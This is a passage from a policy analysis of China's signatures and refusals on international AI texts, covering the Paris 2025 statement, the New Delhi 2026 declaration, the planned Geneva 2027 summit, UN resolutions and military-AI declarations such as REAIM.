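The Chinese government seems to have at least tolerated what these companies and institutes did. Zhipu made a widely publicized promise at a summit that Chinese officials attended, in a text that gave its home government a role. Two more companies signed nine months later. A ministry's think tank helped run a similar pledge in China and was also part of CnAISDA.

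Singer argues that China often prepares to accept an international idea by first creating its own version, as it did when it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing at Bletchley. On this view, the domestic pledge and CnAISDA are steps towards the commitments China did not sign in Seoul. President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", which MIRI quotes, suggests that the top of the government is now also concerned about the danger.

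But tolerance does not prove consent, and the timing also weakens the argument. Only Zhipu's pledge, Tse's speech and the early work on the scientific report date from around the Seoul summit. The domestic pledge followed seven months later and CnAISDA nearly nine months later, so they may reflect a change of policy after the summit and are poor evidence of what officials thought on 22 May 2024.

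The participants also had their own reasons to take part. Signing an international pledge could help a start-up win foreign customers, and experts gained influence by representing China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. That motive is also the best-supported explanation for China's signature at Bletchley.

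No company or scientist could accept the Seoul ministers' plans on behalf of the Chinese government. Zhipu could promise to limit its own models, but only the state could recognise a duty to promote external evaluation or agree to share data with other governments. The domestic pledge does not settle either matter, because its organisers asked Chinese companies to report to a Chinese think tank. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but China has not joined their network.

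## The Paris statement of February 2025, which China signed

On 11 February 2025 the Chinese government signed the main text of the Paris summit, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The United States and Britain did not. The statement is mostly about access to AI, sustainability and help for developing countries, and it contains no warning like the one Britain wrote for the Bletchley declaration. A government could have signed it without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, so China's signature does not show that it took the dangers of AI more seriously than Britain did.

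### What the governments agreed on

The statement has six numbered paragraphs and is about 800 words long, somewhat shorter than the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
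- encouraging uses of AI that are good for workers and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The signatories also stressed "the need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries to build AI capacity. Governments at Bletchley had described a better understanding of frontier risks as urgent, but in Paris they used the word only about inequality and capacity.

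The practical measures were modest. The signatories announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, discussed AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. The platform was the most concrete of these measures. A footnote names its nine founding members, which include France, India, Germany and Kenya, but not China. CSIS's explainer *France's AI Action Summit* found comparatively few concrete actions in the statement.

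The change of subject was deliberate. According to CSIS, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to convey optimism and opportunity more than risk management. The British had limited their summit to about 100 people, whereas the French hosted more than 1,000 and announced over €109 billion of planned investment in France. Participants at side events discussed the loss of human control over AI, but the organisers kept it out of the main text.

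### The paragraph on trust and safety

The signatories discussed safety mainly in the three sentences of the fifth paragraph. They accepted that societies can enjoy AI's benefits only by "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

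Information integrity is the only specific risk in that paragraph. The term covers problems such as disinformation, which Chinese regulators already policed. The statement does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or weapons. It also leaves out the external evaluations and shared test data that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

The governments also did not take up the thresholds for severe risk in Paris, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals in time for this summit. The statement notes "voluntary commitments" without endorsing them. These presumably include the companies' Seoul pledge, which does require thresholds. China therefore had no opportunity in Paris to accept or reject the part of the Seoul plan that might have troubled it most.

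Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the statement did not build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". The Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS.

There is no sign that the hosts weakened the paragraph during the summit. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February has the same three sentences. The main substantive change after that date was in the paragraph on governance, where the signatories replaced a reference to "mapping" existing work with a promise to take note of discussions in international forums. The 7 February version does not show what negotiators had added or removed earlier, or at whose request.

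The Paris statement commends the Seoul summit, so by signing it China praised a meeting whose ministerial statement it had not joined. This slightly weakens the idea that China stayed out of the ministerial statement because it resented the Seoul format. A government with a serious grievance might have asked the French to remove the compliment, although it might also have thought one polite sentence not worth disputing. Praising the summit does not mean that China endorsed the ministerial statement.

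### How many signed

Reports give different numbers of signatories, mostly because the counts date from different times and include different kinds of members. The French presidency's release of 11 February lists 58 states, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct count is 57. The list also includes the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the United Nations and private organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face.

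Cao (2025), in the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all*, counts 58 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the African Union, as signatories. This matches the French list if Estonia, which appears there twice, is counted twice. *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, gives 61 countries. CSIS also gives 61, but describes them as "countries and regional blocs".

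The higher figure of 61 probably includes four countries that signed after the original 57. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that, according to the French presidency, more countries could sign in the hours after the event. China was on the first list, so the uncertainty does not affect its signature.

### Zhang Guoqing in Paris

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, as Xi Jinping's special representative. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 7 February that he would attend at the host's invitation (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). Zhang was a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. He far outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had represented China at Bletchley.

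Some of the rise in rank from Wu to Zhang may have been a matter of protocol. Wu had attended a ministers' session, whereas Zhang stood with heads of state and government in the official photograph in Paris, where a vice-minister would have looked out of place.

Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) gives the fullest official account of Zhang's speech. Zhang described AI as an important driving force for a new technological and industrial revolution and said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements". He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution to governance. He asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, make AI's benefits more inclusive and improve global governance. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that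 month.

Zhang referred to the "opportunities and challenges" of AI, but Xinhua reported no warning from him about catastrophe or loss of control. He may have said more than the agency published, as Wu had at Bletchley. Still, the themes in Xinhua's report closely match the summit's programme, and nothing in it suggests that China pressed for a firmer text on safety.

### Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos

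A more senior Chinese official, Ding Xuexiang, had used much stronger language three weeks earlier, on 21 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Ding is a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body.

In his prepared address (Ding, *Davos 2025*, 2025), Ding treated AI as a matter of growth and access. He wanted to help developing countries build AI infrastructure and said that gaps between rich and poor countries were widening. He gave the warning afterwards, in answer to a question. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) officially summarizes his answer.

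Ding warned that if countries descended into "a disorderly competition" over AI, it would become a "gray rhino", a large danger that people can see coming but neglect. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, since a driver on a motorway would not dare to accelerate without knowing that they worked. He wanted the United Nations to take a central role so that AI would not become a "Pandora's box", and cited its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. He said China would not engage in "excessive international competition".

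Concordia AI thought this showed heightened concern. According to its newsletter, no senior Chinese official had previously applied either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international race in AI. Chinese leaders rarely call a particular risk a gray rhino, and when they used the term about finance, the government also tended to act. Concordia AI also noted that the remarks were consistent with China's usual criticism of American export controls.

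Ding described a danger from competition between countries, not from an AI system that deceives its supervisors or escapes human control, so his words do not meet the definition of catastrophic-risk language in the way the Bletchley Declaration does. But he is one of the seven most powerful people in China, and his comparison with nuclear and biological risks is graver than anything in the Paris statement. Chinese leaders evidently had no rule that winter against speaking publicly about serious AI risk. Ding's warning does not appear in the reported parts of Zhang's speech or in the text Zhang endorsed.

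### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government gave no official reason, so its position has to be inferred from a speech by Vice-President JD Vance and press reports. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and criticised the European Union's rules on online content and privacy.

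The speech does not fully explain why the United States refused to sign this particular statement, since the signatories did not agree to regulate anything. The reported objections to the wording fit the text better. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. RTHK (2025) reported that a source close to the organisers was not surprised by the refusal, given the American stance on regulation.

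Vance also attacked China without naming it. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, quotes his warning that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". No report suggests that the Americans refused to sign because China was going to.

Britain's objection was almost the reverse of Vance's. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

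Ministers kept to this explanation. Vallance (2025) used nearly the same words two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, as did Twycross (2025) in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. Neither said which questions the statement should have answered. The statement covers only civil uses of AI, but that does not seem to explain the complaint about national security, because according to its footnote the earlier summits had taken the same approach, and Britain signed then.

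Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied American influence, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn’t about the US." The denial is not conclusive, but if the official reason was sincere, Britain refused because the text was too weak on security. In that case, its refusal is no evidence that it was unwilling to warn of catastrophe. China's signature is likewise little evidence that Beijing was willing to do so.

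### How Chinese media used the refusals

On 12 February, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about Vance's remarks and the US refusal. Guo replied that China takes "the safety and security of AI seriously" and supports open-source technology, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). He objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference" and to stretching the idea of national security too far, but did not name the United States or comment on its decision.

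State-run newspapers were more direct. On 13 February, China Daily's global edition ran a front-page story, *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), that opened with the American refusal. According to Cao, America's absence from the pledge made Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. The longer version, which the Hong Kong edition carried the next day, does not mention that Britain also refused. Britain's complaint about security would have complicated a story in which China supported cooperation and America rejected it.

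Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign. It then quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that a "hegemonic mentality" was disrupting cooperation on AI. Gong (2025), in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, a comment article in the science ministry's newspaper, also mentioned the two refusals alongside China's signature.

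CGTN made the most use of Western voices. It accurately reported Britain's explanation for refusing to sign and quoted a British fact-checking charity that criticised the government for that decision. It also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Amodei wanted the summit to treat the pace of the technology with more urgency, so his criticism also applied to the statement that China had signed. But readers could easily take it as criticism of the American refusal.

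Not every outlet took this line. Xinhua's report on Zhang's visit did not mention the refusals at all.

### Why China signed

The best-supported explanation for China's signature is that the text resembled its own programme. Much of what Beijing had requested in the Initiative and Wu at Bletchley appears in the statement in some form.

| What China had sought | What the Paris statement contains |
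|---|---|
| Equal access to AI, without technological monopolies | Wider access, and "avoiding market concentration" |
| Help for developing countries | Assistance with "capacity-building" |
| Freedom to regulate in its own way | Countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" |
| A central role for the United Nations | A renewed commitment to a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, as outlined in a UN agreement |
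| Support for open-source AI | Solutions "focusing on open AI models" |
| An end to restrictions on the sale of technology | Nothing |

The open-source passage is a gain over the Bletchley Declaration, which did not mention open source. The signatories also mentioned the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next milestones.

A few passages were less comfortable for China. The statement refers to human rights law and gender equality, and acknowledges the G7's Hiroshima Process. But the G7's work appears in a long list with UN resolutions and the African Union's AI strategy, and China signed. Beijing evidently accepts a mention of rules written by rich democracies, at least if the signatories only acknowledge them, whereas the leaders in Seoul promised to support them.

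Guo's account of the signature supports this explanation. He said it showed China's "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI". He also claimed that the summit had praised China's work on a UN resolution about capacity-building. The statement contains no such praise and acknowledges the General Assembly's resolutions only in general terms. But his emphasis suggests that Beijing valued the statement as a way to promote development and gain recognition for its diplomacy.

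Relations with France probably helped too. Zhang met Macron on 10 February and spoke of developing the relationship over the next 60 years. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and, by Xinhua's account, said France upheld its "strategic autonomy", a phrase Beijing likes because it implies some distance from Washington. Relations with France may explain why China sent someone so senior, but they explain the signature less well, because China could have sent Zhang and still declined to endorse a text it disliked.

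Another possibility is that China wanted to look cooperative as Washington withdrew. Chinese newspapers made use of the contrast, and Hallam reported that the signature surprised some observers. But the newspaper articles appeared afterwards and do not show that officials signed for that reason. Before the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman had said that China hoped to use it to strengthen communication and cooperation (CGTN, 2025). China had also signed at Bletchley when the Americans did, so it did not need their absence as a reason to sign.

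The sudden success of DeepSeek gave China's presence more weight. In January the Chinese start-up had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent. China Daily linked this to the summit and presented DeepSeek as proof that AI could be cheap and widely shared. At a side event, the former vice-minister Fu Ying argued that open-source release helps people find and fix safety problems, while Yoshua Bengio worried that bad actors could misuse open models, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*.

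The Bletchley warning about frontier AI had largely concerned American technology. Because of DeepSeek, a similar warning in February 2025 would have applied more obviously to Chinese models. The Paris statement contained no such warning, so China's signature does not show whether it would still have endorsed one.

### How much the signature and the attendance count

China's signature in Paris is weak evidence of its views on catastrophic risk, because a government could have signed the statement whether it worried deeply about losing control of AI or thought the idea absurd. The signature also doesn't show whether China avoids operational commitments, because the text contained hardly any. The statement's praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits adds a little evidence, since a government that had come to regret the Bletchley warning might have resisted that praise, but praising a summit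 is much weaker than repeating its declaration.

Concordia AI agrees that the Paris meeting failed to produce concrete safety measures, but it regards China's decision to send a vice-premier as a "significant elevation" of the country's diplomacy compared with Bletchley. Table.Media, a German news service, treated China's signature as a sign of cooperation.

This argument has some merit. Politburo members have little time to spare, and sending one as Xi's personal representative tied Xi more closely to the summits. That may make Chinese ministries take later invitations more seriously. China's conduct in Paris is therefore reasonable evidence that it wanted a prominent place in international talks on AI, as it had at Bletchley.

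Zhang's attendance shows much less about what wording on AI's dangers China would accept. The summit was about investment, access and innovation, and he spoke mostly about those subjects, according to the official report. Ding's answer at Davos is better evidence that China's leaders are concerned, although he was speaking for his own government and did not have to accept another country's wording.

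## The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which China endorsed with little presence

China sent a small delegation led by a vice-minister to the fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, and endorsed the summit's declaration. So did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration contains no warning of extreme danger and no government promises that an outsider could check. China's endorsement is useful evidence on whether Beijing signs only for friendly hosts, but very little evidence of how it would respond to another text like Bletchley's.

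### The seven pillars

India organised the summit around seven "Chakras", or pillars, and the declaration has a short part on each. The governments usually make a general remark about the benefits of AI and then acknowledge one or two voluntary projects. These are the projects in the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published:

| Pillar | What the governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
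| Democratizing AI Resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and Trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
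| Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

In six of the seven parts, the governments "take note of" a project, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without promising support. The firmest wording is that the principles for efficient AI "would guide us". At Bletchley the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention another summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

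Some of the text suited Beijing. The governments promised to respect "national sovereignty", spoke well of open-source AI "where appropriate", and wanted all countries to be able to develop and use the technology. But the declaration does not mention restrictions on the sale of technology or the United Nations, which China wants at the centre of AI governance.

### Security in place of safety

The declaration has two paragraphs on secure and trusted AI. In them, the governments called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to AI's benefits. They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of industry-led voluntary measures, and of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

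That last sentence resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments described "deepening our understanding" of frontier AI's risks as urgent. The New Delhi version refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and does not mention urgency. The New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "frontier", and it contains no language about catastrophic risk. It also does not mention the earlier summits, which the signatories in Paris had praised.

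It is not known who preferred "security" to "safety". The choice suited Beijing, whose own Initiative uses only "security" in English, but Washington also had reasons to avoid "safety". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Washington had by then renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to the plans that ministers made in Seoul, because it too is about sharing the means of testing AI. Governments planned in Seoul to share evaluation data themselves, but in New Delhi they only recognised work under way on a collection that "all can access and adapt to their contexts", and none undertook to contribute to it.

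Speakers at the summit discussed extreme risk, but none of that discussion appeared in the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told delegates that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*.

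India also announced separate voluntary pledges by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, companies would work together on evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, they would make AI work better in under-represented languages. The name resembles that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul, but the New Delhi pledges include no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

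### Who came from China

India had invited China to the summit by the end of December 2025. Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) cited analysts who saw the invitation as an Indian effort to engage a major player in AI. By 5 February there were reports that a vice-minister from the Ministry of Science and Technology would probably lead China's delegation.

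The vice-minister, Chen Jiachang, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. The fullest account of his visit comes from his own ministry, through I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University that studies the international governance of AI. Chen presented Xi Jinping's Initiative, called AI a driving force of a new industrial transformation, and said it also brought "risks and challenges" that countries had to face together. He promised to help carry out a UN resolution on building AI capacity and to support countries in the Global South. The account gives no examples of the risks.

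Chen held the same rank in the same ministry as Wu Zhaohui, China's delegate to Bletchley, and ranked far below Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who went to Paris. Officials from the Foreign Ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at the Tsinghua institute, joined the delegation as an expert and took part in a side event on the science of frontier AI safety.

This seems at first to conflict with Perrigo's report that China was "all but absent". A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* likewise called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". Both cite the Chinese New Year, which fell in the same week. The most likely explanation is that they describe the whole event, a trade fair with hundreds of thousands of visitors, where a few Chinese officials would have been easy to miss and Chinese companies and researchers had mostly stayed at home.

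The holiday explains the low attendance better than it explains Chen's rank. Beijing might have sent someone more senior in a different week, or it might not have wanted to send a vice-premier to India.

No Chinese official seems to have commented publicly on the endorsement. The ministry's account, which Tsinghua put online a week after India released the declaration, refers to the summit's "final documents" but doesn't mention that China endorsed one. The day after the Paris summit, by contrast, a Foreign Ministry spokesman explained what China's signature showed.

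China took part in the preparations through Liang Zheng, vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute, who was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the final documents. His recommendations are not public, so it is unclear whether they affected the wording on security.

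Beijing also had time to read the text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit was due to open. It matches the published declaration apart from grammar and spelling corrections and small changes to how it refers to the participants.

### The return of the United States and Britain

The American endorsement looks strange because the day before, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy and head of the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also advised countries against joining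 international efforts that were "purely symbolic".

Kratsios had little to object to in the New Delhi Declaration. Before the Paris summit, the Americans had reportedly disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive AI", and neither adjective is in the New Delhi text. Kratsios complained about an "atmosphere of fear" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories had supported that dialogue, but the New Delhi text leaves it out. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that the declaration's framing fitted the Trump administration's positions. Brookings took the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, and it means Washington did not have to give anything up.

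Britain's return is harder to explain. It had said that the Paris statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The New Delhi Declaration addresses both even less, apart from general remarks about the security of AI systems, so Britain should have refused again by the same standard. Perhaps it had objected to a passage in the Paris statement that it never identified, did not want to disappoint India, or found it easier to sign once the Americans had. Its decision to sign casts some doubt on the official reason for the Paris refusal but does not prove that reason false.

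Kratsios also implicitly criticized China, saying that when "competitor nations" announce breakthroughs in frontier models, American companies "recognize the tell-tale signs of American innovation". The United States and China still endorsed the same declaration, as they had at Bletchley. They could do so without trusting each other, because nothing in the text required either to rely on the other.

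### From 88 endorsers to 92

News reports give at least four totals for the number of endorsers. The totals differ because governments kept joining and some reports count international organisations as well as countries, but they are all consistent with each other.

| Total | Source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Daily Sabah, on the announcement of 21 February | 86 countries and two organisations |
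| 89 | Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) | Bangladesh joined |
| 91 | IANS, 24 February | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| 92 | India's Ministry of External Affairs | Colombia joined |

The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, the United States and Britain are on both the embassy's and the ministry's full lists. India's first announcement of the endorsers already included China and the United States.

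India released the declaration late on Saturday 21 February, although many had expected it on Friday, according to Fortune (2026). The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so the hosts were probably waiting for endorsements rather than still negotiating. On Friday India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had expected at least 70 endorsements.

### What New Delhi adds

China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration counts against the idea that its relations with the host determine whether it signs. Perrigo describes China as India's "strategic adversary", and the two countries' troops had clashed on their border in 2020. China had much less difficult relations with South Korea, yet it is missing from the statement ministers adopted in Seoul.

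Improving relations with India weaken the contrast. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had visited China in August 2025. In a WeChat statement reported by NDTV, India's consul general in Shanghai described Beijing's participation in the summit as a sign of "growing positive momentum". The Free Press Journal's *China Likely To Send Delegation To India's AI Summit Amid Improving Ties* (2026) interpreted it in the same way. So Beijing may have had a diplomatic reason to endorse India's text. Still, India remained a rival, so China evidently does not limit its endorsements to declarations by friendly governments.

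The New Delhi summit also shows that China can endorse a declaration with only a modest delegation present. It endorsed this one in a week when much of the country was on holiday, which makes slow clearance in Beijing a slightly less plausible explanation for what happened in Seoul. However, the New Delhi text contained nothing for Chinese officials to dispute, and they had an expert who had followed the preparations.

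China's endorsement of the declaration, like its signature in Paris, is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders think about the danger of AI. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel, during or soon after wars with each other, so it cannot have required much of anyone. It would have been remarkable if China had refused.

The New Delhi Declaration does not warn of catastrophic risk, but this omission cannot be attributed to China. No draft or official account indicates that Beijing asked India to leave out such a warning. India wanted a summit about development, and the American delegate used his speech to welcome the move away from safety.

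### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, immediately before or after AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

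NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Frontier risk is not one of them. The second priority is broad enough to include loss of control, but it could just as easily lead to another paragraph like New Delhi's. The Swiss are planning preparatory events, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, where participants could still press for something more specific.

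Human rights may be the more difficult subject for Beijing in Geneva. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council said that a summit would let it highlight international law and fundamental rights. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, raised the subject again in July 2026, speaking for about 40 countries at the UN's Global Dialogue. Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l’IA à Genève aura lieu* reports that he wanted AI "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. China has accepted mild references to human rights at earlier summits, but a passage on surveillance would come much closer to criticizing China's own practice.

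## Texts outside the summit series that China joined or refused

The host, guest list, subject and firmness of the text all changed from one AI summit to the next, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered to Beijing. A few other texts from the same years help separate these explanations. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. That September it declined to endorse a text on military AI that called for human control of nuclear weapons. But two months later it accepted a similar principle in talks with President Joe Biden.

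### Two resolutions at the United Nations

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted, without a vote. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors, and co-sponsoring a draft is a clearer sign of support than not objecting to it. Beijing evidently did not refuse to endorse AI texts simply because Americans had written them.

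The resolution covers only civil uses of AI and is mostly about economic development. It warns that badly designed or malicious systems could deepen inequality, undermine reliable information, violate human rights and make accidents more likely. It also encourages states to promote the testing of systems before release. It does not mention catastrophic harm or people losing control of AI, so the warnings China accepted here were less grave than the one it had signed at Bletchley four months earlier.

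The passages on human rights were probably harder for Beijing to accept. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which is firmer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. China co-sponsored it anyway, so the milder references to human rights in the Seoul ministers' statement are less likely to be what kept China from signing two months later.

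China then put forward its own resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. The text includes a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that Beijing could use against American limits on chip sales. But it does not mention export controls, so Washington could support the resolution without changing its policy.

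Each government had accepted a text written by its main rival, and each may have done so partly to secure the other's support. It was also easier for China to agree to an American draft in the Assembly, because American diplomats had negotiated theirs with the other members for months, which gave China more opportunity to change it than a summit guest usually has. American authorship therefore didn't stop China from agreeing at the UN, but China might not accept an American draft elsewhere.

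### The American declaration on military AI

China had already stayed out of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in February 2023. By mid-November, less than two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, 45 countries had joined. Wang's report for the South China Morning Post, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among them.

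The declaration contains ten measures, and the State Department expected participants to continue with expert exchanges, shared practices and help for countries with less expertise. Neither it nor the Bletchley Declaration is legally binding, so they differ most obviously in subject.

Analysts cited by Wang thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. That is plausible, but Beijing did not give this reason. China might also have disliked joining a finished American text supported largely by American allies and partners. China's support for the American resolution at the UN four months later fits both explanations, since that resolution did not cover military AI and every UN member could take part in negotiating it.

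### The meetings on responsible military AI

A separate series of international meetings, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023. China endorsed the text of the first meeting but not that of the second or third.

About 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the "call to action" in The Hague. The German broadcaster DW described it as modest and not legally binding. China's representative, Tan Jian, told the meeting that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN.

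The second meeting took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, less than four months after the AI summit there. South Korea hosted it with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), 96 countries sent representatives and 61 endorsed the meeting's "Blueprint for Action". About 30, including China, India and Israel, did not.

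The blueprint was more detailed than the text from The Hague. It discussed what risk assessments armed forces should make and called for "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using military AI, including human judgement over the use of force. It also aimed to stop terrorists and other groups from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Ministers at the AI summit in May had described a similar danger in a statement that China did not sign either.

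The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first meeting had been about creating shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". He later wrote that principles and agreements were needed "to confront countries that break rules". The blueprint contained no penalties, but his comment shows how one government might use such a text against another. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that moving too fast could put many countries off.

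China did not explain its decision. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked for comment, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and a foreign ministry spokesperson gave no reason either. China came closest to giving a reason at the ministers' roundtable, where it pointed out that it had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

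The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada took this remark as a sign that Beijing prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. It also reported that observers suspected China wanted to be free to bring AI into its armed forces as quickly as possible, because it was competing with the United States and had trouble obtaining advanced chips. The second explanation explains more, since China had endorsed the earlier text from The Hague, which also came from a meeting outside the UN.

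At both meetings in Seoul, China sent a delegation but did not join a more detailed successor to a general text it had endorsed the year before. India and Israel signed the ministers' statement in May but refused the blueprint in September. They evidently saw an important difference between the two texts, and China may have had a different reason for staying out of each.

The third meeting, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. China did not, but its refusal is less informative because the United States, the other leading military power in AI, also declined.

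### Human control of nuclear weapons

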